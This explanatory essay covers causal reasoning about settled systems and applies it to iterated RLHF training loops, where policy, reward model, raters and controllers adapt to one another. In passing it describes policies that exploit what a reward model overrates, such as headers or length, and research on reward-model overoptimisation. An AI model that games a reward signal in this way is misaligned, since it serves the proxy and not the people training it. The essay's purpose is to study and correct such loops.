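# Predicting the effect of changing one part of an AI training loop that has settled into equilibrium

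## How AI training loops work and what it means to change one part

Developers usually train AI models in loops whose parts adapt to one another. The model being trained, called the policy, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A second model, the reward model, scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The developers then refit the reward model using the policy's new responses and start another round. After enough rounds, the parts may stop changing, and quantities such as response length, average score and distance from the starting model then have stable relationships with one another. Predictions based on those relationships about the effect of changing one part are sometimes right and sometimes wrong even about the direction of the effect.

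Suppose a policy fills its answers with headers and bulleted lists because the reward model gives such answers high scores. The team training it edits the reward model to give headers lower scores, and wants to know whether the headers will disappear or only become less common, and whether something else the reward model overrates, such as length, will replace them. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams currently find out. They add penalties, retrain on more or cleaner data, combine several reward models or check a fraction of the samples against a stronger judge, and then do a training run to see what happens. A run takes hundreds of hours of computing on specialised chips, so teams test most edits on short runs or not at all. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) addresses the general problem of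 predicting what policy training would produce under a new reward function, without running the training.

### The loop, step by step

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes its usual form. Developers take a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They keep a copy of the result as the reference policy, written π0. They then sample two responses to each of many prompts, and human raters choose the better response in each pair.

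From these choices the developers fit the reward model. Write r(x, y) for the score it gives to response y on prompt x. A popular assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties scores to choices:

P(raters prefer y1 to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)]))

When two responses have equal scores, raters split evenly between them. When the scores differ by 1, 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response, and when they differ by 2, 88% do. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

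The next stage is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm also applies a KL penalty for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the reference policy. Developers need a constraint like this because the reward model was trained only on the kind of responses the reference policy produces, and its scores become unreliable for very different ones.

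Many projects stop after one pass. In iterated RLHF, developers continue by sampling fresh responses from the newly trained policy, collecting preferences on them, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) study this process, which they describe as widespread practice in industry, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four such rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. Instead of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters to supply the preferences and judge the results.

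Developers repeating this loop must also decide whether to fit the new reward model on the latest preferences alone, on all the preferences so far, or on a sample from each round. They must decide whether to train the policy against the newest reward model or an average of all of them, and whether to restart the policy from the fine-tuned model or continue from where it stopped. These decisions determine how strongly one part of the loop responds to another. For example, if every round contributes the same amount of data and the developers keep all of it, the newest responses make up only a quarter of the reward model's training data by the fourth round. A sudden change in the policy then affects the reward model less than it would if the developers kept only the latest batch.

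A loop can also run without fresh human labels. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the reward model first ranks pairs of the policy's responses, and the policy trains on the rankings. The developers then pair the new policy's responses with the old policy's responses to the same prompts, filter out doubtful pairs, and train the reward model on the assumption that the new responses are better. The loop stops when no new version of the policy beats the previous one by a set margin, as scored by the current reward model. Such a loop can settle with both models in agreement even though no person has checked either of them along the way.

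### Other parts that adapt

Researchers have studied the policy and the reward model most closely, but training loops often contain other parts. Some include an adversary, a model trained to write prompts on which the policy fails. As the policy learns to withstand one kind of attack, training pushes the adversary toward another.

Many loops also contain automatic controllers, rules that adjust a training setting in response to a measurement. A typical controller measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. It increases the weight of the KL penalty when that distance is above a target and reduces it when the distance is below. An engineer who edits the reward model in such a loop will therefore also change the penalty's weight indirectly.

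Raters' judgments change as they learn the guidelines, tire of mannerisms they have seen many times, and start comparing each answer with what they have come to expect. Raters also disagree with each other. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two well-known RLHF projects in which pairs of raters agreed on 68% and 72% of comparisons, so changing who does the rating can alter the reward model even when the responses stay the same. Users enter the loop after release. They discover what the model does well and bring it more of that work, so if the developers train on those conversations, the policy's behavior influences the prompts it is later trained on.

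### What the policy is trained towards

For the policy's part of the loop there is an exact mathematical target. With the reward model frozen, training seeks the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. In the second, the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved: it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π(y | x) / π0(y | x)), and it equals zero only when the two policies are identical. The weight β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a given departure. If the training could choose freely among all possible policies, the best one would be

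π*(y | x) = π0(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. In words, each response keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A response that the reference policy would never give stays at zero whatever its score. The short form, π* proportional to π0 · exp(r/β), drops the Z.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π* is the unique optimum by rewriting the objective for a single prompt as β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is a penalty for differing from π*, and it is zero only when π equals π*.

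Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence. In their interpretation, the reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution. They argue that this also explains the purpose of the penalty. Without it, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response, even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, and the model would lose its variety.

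Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one plain and one with headers, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The answer with headers scores 0.5 higher, and β is also 0.5. The formula multiplies the odds of the answer with headers by exp(0.5/0.5), about 2.7, so the trained policy uses headers 73% of the time. If the team now edits the reward model to take 0.5 off that answer's score, the two answers score the same and the share with headers falls to 50%. Taking 0.5 off both scores instead would leave it at 73%. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so an edit matters only if it changes the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

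The formula is a good guide to which way training pushes a policy, but a much less certain guide to where training ends, because real policies may not reach π*. Hamidieh and colleagues note that limited model capacity and imperfect optimisation can both leave a policy short of it. The small values of β used in practice are another reason for caution. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, β is 0.005 and scores are measured in standard deviations. The formula would then multiply the odds of a response that scores a tenth of a standard deviation higher by exp(20), or nearly half a billion. The policies in those experiments levelled off well before reaching the change the formula predicts for an edit.

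### Equilibrium and the ways of disturbing it

A loop is in equilibrium when its own update rules no longer change any component. The result may still be bad, and the policy may not have reached the maximum of J. Small details of the rules matter. For example, some developers measure the KL penalty in each round from the previous round's policy, and others from a fixed starting point. If the reward model never changed, the policy in the fixed version would stop changing after one full round. In the moving version, ten full rounds would produce a policy proportional to π0 · exp(10r/β), as if β were ten times smaller, and each further round would push it further in the same direction.

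To see what an equilibrium between two adapting parts looks like, return to the headers and let the raters react. Suppose that they grow less fond of headers as headers become common, so that after each refit the reward model's score gap in favour of headers is

g = 1.23 − s

where s is the share of answers with headers. The policy, trained each time from the same reference policy with β = 0.5, follows the earlier formula: log(s / (1 − s)) = g / β. The loop settles at the one point that satisfies both equations, with s at 73% and g at 0.5.

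An engineer can disturb this loop with a clamp or a mechanism change. A clamp, or "perfect intervention", fixes a variable at a chosen value. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (2021) gives the standard definition, in which a constant replaces the rule that normally sets the variable, removing every causal arrow that points into it. Fixing s at 0.2 is usually written do(s = 0.2). A mechanism change, or "soft intervention", alters the rule but leaves the variable free to respond. *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (Blom and Mooij, 2021) allows a soft intervention to change the numbers or the form of an equation, but not which variables appear in it.

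In the example, the team could clamp the share of headers, s, by reformatting the responses so that exactly 20% of them have headers when the raters see them. The policy then has no influence on s. The raters' rule still operates, and the score gap, g, rises to 1.03, about double its earlier value. If the team later stops reformatting, the policy trains against that larger gap, and the share of headers jumps to 89% before the loop settles back to 73%. Adding a penalty on headers to the reward model is a mechanism change, because it alters the rule for g but leaves both g and s free to move.

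Both of these changes last. In *Intervening and Letting Go*, the philosopher of science Weinberger distinguishes a clamp, which holds a change in place, from a shock, a momentary push after which the system can return to its old state. One batch of badly labelled preferences would be a shock if the developers discarded it after a single round. Lasting changes are the relevant kind for settled systems, so Blom and Mooij define a causal effect at equilibrium as the difference between the old resting point and the one the system reaches with the change kept in place, provided that it comes to rest again.

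A lasting change has two effects that are often confused: the effect with the rest of the loop held fixed, and the effect after the rest has adapted. Suppose the team permanently subtracts 0.5 from the score of answers with headers. In the first round, before the raters react, the score gap between answers with and without headers falls to zero, and the share with headers drops from 73% to 50%, or 23 points. Because headers are now rarer, the raters mind them less, and the next reward model scores them higher. The share rises to 61%, falls to 56%, rises to 59%, and settles near 58%, 15 points below where it started. A team that measured the change only in a short run would overestimate its lasting effect by about half.

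Adaptation can also cancel an effect entirely. In Weinberger's example, turning on an oven in a room with a thermostat may raise the temperature five minutes later but make no difference an hour later.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make the same separation in the mathematics of the loop. Let θ stand for the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) for the reward model's parameters after refitting to that policy's responses. A small change in θ then changes the policy's objective by

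dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the effect with the reward model held fixed, and the second is the effect that occurs because the reward model adapts. Standard training algorithms follow only the first term.

### Which way the arrows point

Suppose the team studies its records instead of running experiments. It has three settled versions of the loop, identical except for β. At β = 1, headers appear in 64% of answers and the reward model's score gap in favour of headers is 0.59. At β = 0.5 the figures are 73% and 0.50, and at β = 0.25 they are 83% and 0.40. Across these versions, the more the reward model favours headers, the fewer headers there are. But under the policy's rule, a larger reward always produces more headers at any fixed β, so it would be a mistake to read the pattern as causal and raise the reward to get rid of headers. By varying β, the team has measured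 how the raters react to the policy, but its records contain no separate measurement of how the policy reacts to the reward.

Equations alone do not settle such questions, because an equation has no direction. Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, addressed the problem in 1953 with a method called causal ordering. The method reads the direction of causation from the order in which a set of equations can be solved. The standard illustration is the gas law,

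PV = kT

which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a fixed quantity of gas, with k a constant. One can rearrange it to put any of the three on the left, and nothing in it marks one variable as the cause of another.

If the gas is in a sealed, rigid container that sits in a large bath of warm water, the bath fixes the temperature and the walls fix the volume. This adds two equations, T = a constant and V = a constant, and each can be solved by itself. The gas law, P = kT/V, can be solved for the pressure only after these two. Temperature and volume are solved first, so they are the causes, and pressure is their effect. If the bath's absolute temperature rises by 10%, the pressure rises by 10% and the volume stays the same.

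Now suppose the lid is replaced by a freely sliding piston with a weight on it. The piston comes to rest only when the gas pushes up as hard as the weight pushes down, so at rest the weight fixes the pressure. The bath still fixes the temperature. The equations for T and P can now be solved first, and the gas law then gives the volume, V = kT/P. The same 10% rise in temperature now expands the gas by 10% and leaves the pressure unchanged. The arrow that ran from volume to pressure in the container now runs the other way. The gas law is the same in both cases, but different variables are determined by something outside the gas. Economists and statisticians call such variables exogenous.

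The method requires already knowing which variables are exogenous, as Weinberger stresses in *Reintroducing Dynamics into Static Causal Models*. In the gas example, that knowledge comes from the apparatus, because an experimenter can adjust the water bath at will. The piston equations also hold only when the piston is at rest. While it is moving, pressure and volume influence each other. Setting the piston's velocity and acceleration to zero turns the model of the moving piston into a model of the settled state, a step called equilibration.

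For larger systems, Blom and Mooij describe a procedure that a computer can carry out. The computer pairs each equation with one variable that appears in it, so that every equation and every variable has exactly one partner. Within each equation, it draws arrows from the other variables to the partner. If arrows form a circle, it merges the variables on that circle into a cluster, because they have to be solved for together. If each cluster's equations have a single solution, a mechanism change in one equation can affect only the variables that a chain of arrows connects to that equation.

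Applied to the headers, the procedure pairs the policy's equation with s and the raters' equation with g. Each variable appears in the other's equation, so the arrows form a circle and the two variables merge into one cluster, which β affects from outside. Neither variable comes first, which is why the team could not tell from its records how one depends on the other. If the team freezes the reward model, g becomes exogenous and the arrow runs from the score gap to the share of headers. The arrow runs from the share to the gap if the team instead holds the share fixed and lets the reward model refit. In ordinary one-round RLHF, the frozen reward model has the same role as the walls of the rigid container.

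Weinberger argues in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations* that the set of exogenous variables, those determined outside the system, may also change with the time-scale. Within one round of policy training, the reward model is exogenous. Over ten rounds it is part of the loop, and over a year of deployment the raters' habits and the users' requests are too.

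### The positions in dispute

Researchers disagree about what an engineer should do with a model of the settled state. Dash, in a 2003 dissertation that Weinberger discusses, distrusts such models because fixing a variable, such as a piston's position, can create causal relations that the model did not contain. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, would repair the models by requiring each intervention to specify both the variable it fixes and the equation it replaces. Weinberger would keep the models but limit their use, because a model can be right about some interventions and still fail for those that break the feedback holding the system at rest. Gauthier and colleagues model how the other components respond and include those responses in the calculation. Wang and colleagues forecast the effect of an edit by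 scoring samples from the current policy with the reward model before and after the edit.

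## The case against predicting from equilibrium models

People who use a causal model of a settled system usually start by inferring, from its behavior at rest, which variables cause which. To predict the effect of clamping a variable, they then cut the arrows into it and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, objects that in a real system the order is reversed. The clamp comes first and disturbs the resting state, the other variables move, and the system settles again only after that, if at all.

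### The manipulation postulate and the commutation property

The objection depends on a requirement that Dash and Druzdzel (2001) named the manipulation postulate. As Weinberger states it, a causal model must not contain any variable for which it gives false predictions about interventions. A prediction is false in this sense if physically clamping the variable produces causal relations that could not result from deleting arrows in the model. The requirement is strict, since one such variable disqualifies the whole model. But the main reason to build a causal model instead of a simpler table of correlations is to predict the results of interventions.

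Dash turns the postulate into a test. Let M be a dynamic model, one that describes how each variable changes from moment to moment. Do(M, U = u) is the model after someone clamps the variables U at the values u, and Equilibrate(M, X) is the model after X has come to rest. M has the commutation property if

Equilibrate(Do(M, U = u), X) = Do(Equilibrate(M, X), U = u)

for every choice of U and X. On the left, the clamp comes first and the system then settles, as happens in reality. On the right, the system settles first and the modeller then applies the clamp on paper, which is all that someone with only settled data can do. If the two sides give different causal graphs, the left one is correct.

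### The piston

The sliding piston from the gas-law example is Dash's main counterexample. The model now also includes the upward force F on the underside of the piston and the height H at which the piston rests. With W for the weight on top, A for the piston's area and c for a constant, the equations at rest are

F = W

P = F / A

H = cT / P

The weight sets the force, the force sets the pressure, and the pressure and temperature together set the height.

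Suppose an experimenter fixes the piston at its current height with pins through the cylinder wall. In the settled model, this deletes the arrows into H and changes nothing else, so the model predicts that doubling the weight will still double the pressure and that heating the gas will leave the pressure unchanged. In fact, the pins carry any extra weight, and the cylinder behaves like the rigid container. Temperature and height set the pressure, P = cT/H, and the pressure sets the force, F = AP, so the arrow between force and pressure has reversed. Doubling the weight therefore has no effect on the gas, while heating it raises the pressure.

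The reversal comes from how causal ordering pairs equations with variables. While the piston is moving, Newton's second law determines its acceleration, the gas law determines the pressure P from the current height H, the pressure determines the force F, and the height accumulates from the velocity. At equilibrium the acceleration and velocity drop out, so Newton's law reduces to F = W, where W is the weight, and determines F. The equation linking force and pressure must then determine P, and the gas law must determine H, so each of these equations is paired with a different variable than before. Clamping H in the settled model therefore deletes the gas law, which still holds when the piston is pinned, and keeps F = W, which no longer does. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes a class of models in which the order of clamping and settling makes no difference, but in those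 models each variable keeps the equation it had while the system was moving.

A simpler model of the piston, containing only weight, temperature and height, would not have produced the error. Holding the height fixed would leave nothing to predict, because the experimenter controls all three variables. Adding force and pressure leads to the false prediction, even though both additions are correct. Dash calls this disturbing, because causal modellers are used to moving freely between levels of detail.

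The prediction fails worse when the force is set by hand. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the piston. The settled equations give H = cAT/F, so increasing the force by 10% should lower the piston by about 9%. The engineer raises a movable stage through the chamber and pushes on the piston from below with 10% more force than before. The piston accelerates upward and out of the cylinder. Across settled cylinders at the same temperature, a larger force does go with a lower piston, but only because a heavier weight produces both. The settled graph doesn't show that this intervention leaves the system with no resting state. Dash asks readers to imagine that H stood for the level of cancer in a group of patients, where nobody knows the underlying equations as well as physicists know those of a gas.

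The dynamic model does show why clamping the force is risky. A rising piston lowers the pressure, which reduces the upward force and slows the rise, and clamping the force breaks this loop. Dash generalises this as the structural stability principle: a changing variable can have a stable resting point only if it influences, directly or through other variables, its own highest-order rate of change. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a loop may amplify disturbances instead of damping them. Even an intervention outside the loop can cause a runaway. If someone ties on a helium balloon large enough to make the piston's net weight negative, the piston rises indefinitely, even though every arrow in the model is still in place.

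### What causal-discovery software recovered

The reversed arrows would matter less if they came only from the modeller's algebra, so Dash tested whether they also appear in causal graphs learned from data. Dash simulated the piston and gave the data to the PC algorithm, a standard program that infers causal arrows from which variables are statistically independent of one another. Each run began with random draws for the mass, the temperature and the other sources of noise. The piston then moved without further noise until its height was changing by less than 0.0001 per step or 1,000 steps had passed. Dash collected a snapshot from the start of every run in one database and a snapshot from the end in another. Dash varied the number of records from 100 to 10,000, tried seven noise levels and repeated each combination 100 times.

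The software should recover a graph from the early snapshots in which height and temperature cause pressure, and pressure causes force. The late snapshots should yield the chain from weight to force to pressure to height. With the true gas law, the software found the early graph more often as the number of records grew. It found the late graph most often at around 2,000 records and less often beyond that, although it got fewer than one link wrong on average. Dash suspected that the independence test was at fault, because it assumes straight-line relationships and the gas law is curved. When Dash replaced the gas with a spring, whose force changes in proportion to its compression, the software converged on the expected graph in both cases.

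More data would therefore not protect a modeller. The late graph correctly summarises the late snapshots, and more records strengthen the evidence for it. Yet pinning the piston would produce data with the pattern of the early snapshots, as Dash points out, and the software would then recover the early graph. Sampling time can matter in more complicated ways too. In a simulated bathtub whose quantities settle at different speeds, the software recovered four different graphs in turn as the wait before sampling grew. At the waits tested between 20 and 750 steps, it recovered none of the four.

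### Which models must fail and which cannot

Dash proves that all settled models in a class called RFRE lack the commutation property. A model in this class meets three conditions. It is equilibrated, meaning that it comes from equilibrating some variable X in a dynamic model. It is recursive, meaning that there is no cycle of arrows in the settled graph or within a single instant of the dynamic graph. It is also feedback-resolved, meaning that it still contains at least one variable that X directly affects and that carries X's influence back to X. In the piston model, X is the height, and the pressure is such a variable.

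The proof closely follows the piston example. In any RFRE model, some variable that X affected while the system was moving appears as a cause of X at equilibrium. Clamping X deletes only the arrows that point into it, so the arrow between X and that variable survives in the dynamic model but not in the equilibrium model, and the two resulting graphs cannot match. A further theorem uses the structural stability principle to show that every RFRE model also contains a set of variables whose clamping makes X unstable. Clamping every variable that lies between X and its own rate of change is enough, because this cuts the feedback that stabilizes X.

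Equilibrium models are safe to predict from when the variables that have settled are self-regulating. A variable regulates itself if it appears directly in the equation for its own highest-order rate of change, as the temperature of a cup of coffee does, since hotter coffee cools faster. When such a variable comes to rest, that equation can determine its value, and every other equation can still determine the same variable as before. Dash proves that equilibrating a self-regulating variable and clamping give the same model in either order. Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel (2012), in *Learning Why Things Change*, attribute this to the graph, where the variable has the same causes and effects before and after it settles.

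The theorems do not cover the cases between these groups. In the dissertation, Dash conjectures that equilibrating a variable will violate the property if the variable does not regulate itself and variables from its feedback loop remain in the model, but he had found neither a proof nor a counterexample. Voortman and colleagues later list much the same condition as sufficient for a violation, and attribute it to Dash's papers of 2003 and 2005.

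Dash also argues that failures are common, because every stable system needs feedback and the modeller decides whether to include the intermediate steps of that feedback as variables. One example is a body slowing down in a thick fluid. If the model makes acceleration depend directly on velocity, velocity regulates itself and the settled model is safe. If the modeller includes the drag force as a separate variable, the result is an RFRE model of the same body. The guarantee therefore depends on how the system is described, and adding detail to the model can remove it.

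### Comparing equilibria without a theory of dynamics

Economists had met a related problem decades earlier. In comparative statics, they predict the effect of a change by comparing the resting point before it with the resting point after it. The economist Paul Samuelson argued in *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), which Dash quotes, that for such comparisons to be useful "we must first develop a theory of dynamics". Samuelson's correspondence principle connects the two subjects, and a case with one variable shows how. Let X change at the rate f(X, q), where q is some setting. At rest f = 0, so a small change in q moves the resting point by

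dX/dq = −(∂f/∂q) / (∂f/∂X)

The resting condition f = 0 does not determine the sign of the denominator, ∂f/∂X. But if X returns to its resting point after a small disturbance, ∂f/∂X is ordinarily negative, and X must then move in the direction q pushes it. Predicting the sign of the effect therefore requires knowing how the system behaves away from rest.

With two interacting variables, even a stable system can settle in the direction opposite to the push. The cerebral cortex provides a measured case. It contains excitatory neurons, which make other neurons fire more, and inhibitory neurons, which make them fire less. In a simple model, let E and I be the average firing rates of the two groups, w the strength with which excitatory neurons excite one another, e a constant input, and d an extra input to the inhibitory neurons. With illustrative numbers for the other connections, the resting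 equations are

E = wE − 2I + e

I = 2E − I + d

Solving them gives dI/dd = (1 − w) / (6 − 2w). If both groups respond equally fast, the network is stable whenever w is below 3. With w at 0.5, one extra unit of input raises inhibitory firing by 0.1. With w at 2, it lowers inhibitory firing by 0.5. The inhibitory neurons gain one unit of excitation from the input but lose two because excitatory firing drops by 1. If an experimenter held excitatory firing fixed, the same input would raise inhibitory firing by 0.5, a change of equal size in the opposite direction.

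In *Inhibition stabilization is a widespread property of cortical networks*, Sanzeni, Akitake and colleagues (2020) looked for this reversal in mice whose inhibitory neurons all carried a protein that makes them fire in response to blue light. They shone the light on the visual cortex of awake mice facing a plain grey screen and recorded 167 neurons. They then applied drugs that block the connections between neurons, and classified as inhibitory the 56 neurons that still fired more in response to the light. Before the drugs, 91% of these inhibitory neurons had fired less as the light came on and grew stronger.

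The order of events also fits the explanation. Under a strong pulse of light, average inhibitory firing peaked after 7 milliseconds and fell below its starting level after about 13. The initial rise was only 0.03 extra spikes per neuron per pulse, so a slower measurement would have missed it. Sanzeni and colleagues fitted a two-population model to the data and got a median estimate of 4.7 for the strength of excitatory coupling. Any value above 1 means that the excitatory neurons would be unstable without inhibition. Very strong light raised inhibitory firing again, as the model predicts once the excitatory neurons are nearly silent and their input to the inhibitory neurons can't fall much further.

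The result also depended on how many neurons the light could drive. When Sanzeni and colleagues used a virus to make only some inhibitory neurons of one class sensitive to light, they found no significant drop on average, and only 22 of 42 neurons showed the reversal. In mice bred so that most or all neurons of that class were sensitive, 24 of 27 showed it. The neurons that the light did not drive had complicated the feedback in the virus experiment. *Mechanisms underlying the response of mouse cortical networks to optogenetic manipulation* warns that box-and-arrow diagrams are of limited use for interpreting experiments of this kind.

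The neurons' response to light is better evidence for Samuelson's point than for Dash's theorems. Shining a light adds input but leaves the neurons free to respond, so it changes a mechanism rather than clamping a variable. The resting equations predict the reversal correctly if the modeller knows how strong the connections are and that the network is stable. An arrow marked "increases" from light to inhibitory firing would have given the wrong sign for the settled state.

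### What the argument would require of an AI team

To predict the effect of clamping a variable, a team that fully accepts this argument would have to record the loop before it settles, work out the rule by which each part changes, apply the clamp to those rules, and then calculate where the loop settles. It could not fit a causal graph to settled checkpoints and clamp the variable in that graph.

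Voortman and colleagues offer a method for part of this work. Their algorithm computes the differences between successive measurements, then the differences between those differences, and searches for the level at which other variables act. It then infers the causal arrows within a time step. They prove that it recovers the correct structure from enough data under certain assumptions, one of which is that nothing has yet reached equilibrium. When a piston is at rest, its acceleration is zero whatever the forces on it, so the data no longer show that forces cause acceleration. A team that kept only the final checkpoint of each round would lack the measurements the method needs. The method also assumes that rates of change are the only common causes that may be missing from the records, which is hard to satisfy where raters' expectations shift without anyone measuring them.

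Dash suggests a check based on timing that takes less work. Variables in the same feedback loop must move together, so if one variable visibly settles before all the others, it should be safe to clamp, provided the system stays stable. Dash offers this as a direction for research and does not prove it.

The headers example shows how the same problem could arise in training. Suppose the reward model is frozen, with a score gap g of 0.5 in favor of headers, and β is 0.5. For a reference policy that uses headers half the time, the slope of the objective J with respect to the share of headers s is g − p, where

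p = β · log(s / (1 − s))

is the pull of the KL penalty back toward the reference policy. Training raises s while g exceeds p and stops when they are equal, at 73%. If the team's model contains only s and g, then s regulates itself and the model is safe. Suppose the team also logs p and treats it as a separate variable. At rest, g now appears to set p, and p appears to set s through the formula s = 1 / (1 + exp(−p/β)). This is an RFRE model. According to the formula, lowering p to 0.4 should reduce the share of headers to 69%. But if the team capped the pull at 0.4, for example by clipping the gradient of the penalty, the score gap would always exceed it. Training would keep adding headers until nearly every answer had them.

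Once the raters also react, the equilibrium graph contains a cycle, and the RFRE theorem no longer applies. Clamping the share of headers in that loop still gave the correct score gap, because the raters' rule was known separately. An automatic controller of the KL penalty's weight is more likely to cause problems. It adjusts the weight based on the policy's distance from the reference policy, not on the weight's own value, so the weight does not regulate itself.

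No one has proved that real training loops belong to the class of systems for which equilibrium models must fail. None of Dash's examples is a training loop, and the theorems concern clamps, whereas most edits to a reward model are mechanism changes. The theorems also show that an arrow is wrong, but not how large the resulting error will be. The piston simulations drew noise only once, at the start of each run, because fresh noise kept knocking the piston out of equilibrium, but a training loop draws new prompts and responses at every step. Dash concludes that modellers should keep using equilibrium models, but should either apply the clamp to the dynamic model or check that the equilibrium model has the commutation property.

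## Two defences of equilibrium models

Dash showed that a causal graph of a settled system can give false predictions once someone clamps a variable. Later researchers accept Dash's examples but defend equilibrium models in two ways. Mooij, Bongers, Blom and van Diepen argue that the equations of a settled system correctly predict the effects of clamping, and that the errors come from replacing the equations with a graph of variables. Weinberger argues that the graph is also correct, provided that nobody clamps certain variables. A bathtub that Iwasaki and Simon analysed in 1994 illustrates both defences.

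### The bathtub at rest

Water runs into the tub at a rate Qin and leaves through a drain of size K. The depth D determines the pressure P at the drain, and the pressure and drain size together determine the outflow Qout. While the water level is changing, it rises or falls at a rate proportional to Qin − Qout. Once it has settled, five equations hold. With illustrative numbers, flows in litres per minute, depth in centimetres and pressure in kilopascals, they are

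Qin = 12

K = 4

Qin = Qout

Qout = K · P

P = 0.1 · D

The tap and the drain are set from outside, so the first two equations can be solved on their own. The third then gives an outflow of 12, the fourth a pressure of 12/4 = 3, and the fifth a depth of 30 cm. The drain size enters only at the fourth step, when the outflow is already known, so widening the drain to 6 lowers the pressure to 2 and the depth to 20 cm but leaves the outflow at 12. Opening the tap to 16, with the drain still at 4, raises the outflow to 16, the pressure to 4 and the depth to 40 cm.

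A wider drain lets more water out only at first. The outflow jumps to 18, but the tub is now losing more water than it gains, so the level drops. This lowers the pressure, and the outflow shrinks until it matches the tap again.

As with the piston, coming to rest changes which variable each equation determines:

| Equation at rest | Variable it governs while the level is changing | Variable it determines at rest |
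|---|---|---|
| Qin = 12 | Qin | Qin |
| K = 4 | K | K |
| Qin = Qout | D | Qout |
| Qout = K · P | Qout | P |
| P = 0.1 · D | P | D |

### Clamping equations instead of arrows

Suppose someone adds a hose with a float valve that keeps the depth at exactly 40 cm. The pressure rises to 4 and the outflow to 16 litres a minute, of which the hose supplies 4. A graph of the settled variables has four arrows: Qin → Qout, Qout → P, K → P and P → D. A modeller using this graph would represent the fixed depth by cutting the arrow from P to D, and would wrongly predict that the pressure stays at 3 and the outflow at 12.

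*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) explains how the settled equations can give the right answer. Each equation is labelled with the variable whose rate of change it governed before the system came to rest, as shown in the middle column of the table. To clamp a variable, the modeller replaces the equation labelled with that variable and keeps the rest. Qin = Qout is labelled with the depth, so the modeller replaces it with D = 40. This gives a pressure of 4 and an outflow of 16, the same values as with the hose.

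The method works because of how a clamp acts on a moving system. Let f be the normal rate of change of a variable X, and let a corrective force push X towards a target ξ with strength κ. At rest,

0 = f + κ(ξ − X)

If f is bounded, the equation reduces to X = ξ as κ grows without limit. Clamping X before the system settles therefore gives the same equations as clamping it afterwards, so labelled equations have the commutation property that Dash found missing from the graphs. The method also handles the pinned piston if height and velocity are treated as a single variable. The balance of forces is the equation labelled with height, so pinning the piston removes that equation and leaves the gas law in place.

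Mooij and colleagues point out that a set of equilibrium equations cannot predict the effects of clamps unless the equations are labelled, because otherwise we can't tell which equation to replace. The labels come from the dynamic system, where each equation gives the rate of change of one variable. At equilibrium all these rates are zero, so the equations no longer show which variable each one belongs to.

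The clamped system must also settle. Suppose a pump takes exactly 10 litres a minute out through the drain, whatever the pressure. The outflow's equation becomes Qout = 10, which contradicts Qin = Qout when the tap supplies 12. The contradiction correctly shows that the water level never settles but rises until the tub overflows. Someone who only cut arrows in the causal graph would miss the contradiction and predict a depth of 25 cm.

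The equations can also have a solution that the system never reaches. Mooij and colleagues use the example of the standard predator-prey model, which has a balance point where the numbers of wolves and rabbits would stay constant. But from most starting points, the two populations cycle around it forever. Mooij and colleagues therefore require that the system reach a single resting state from every starting point, both without a clamp and under each clamp whose effect the modeller wants to predict.

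### Graphs that keep the equations

The labelled equations are awkward to draw as a causal graph because the depth, D, does not appear in its own equation, Qin = Qout. Including it requires an equation like D = D + Qin − Qout, which makes the depth a cause of itself. Bongers and Mooij extended the method to random systems and higher-order rates of change. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* notes that their construction can produce such self-cycles for the bathtub.

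Blom, van Diepen and Mooij instead draw a causal ordering graph. They use the pairing and clustering procedure from the headers example but keep the equations in the clusters along with the variables. In the bathtub, every cluster has one equation and one variable, matched as in the last column of the table. Arrows run from variables to clusters, so an arrow runs from the outflow to the cluster that contains Qout = K · P and the pressure.

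To illustrate a mechanism change, Blom, van Diepen and Mooij imagine moving the tub to the Moon. Weaker gravity changes only the equation that relates pressure to depth. That equation is in the same cluster as the depth, and no arrows leave the cluster, so only the depth can change. With a sixth of the gravity, the water would have to be six times as deep to produce the same pressure. This prediction requires only the settled equations and knowledge of which one gravity alters, not labels.

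The graph also predicts the effects of clamping a whole cluster, which means replacing every equation in it and fixing every variable in it. Clamping the drain's cluster can change the pressure and depth but not the outflow. The depth's cluster contains P = 0.1 · D, not the equation that the hose replaces, so clamping it corresponds to holding the depth at 40 cm by turning gravity down by a quarter. The pressure would stay at 3 and the outflow at 12. With the hose, the depth is also 40 cm but the outflow is 16, so "fix the depth" doesn't fully specify an intervention.

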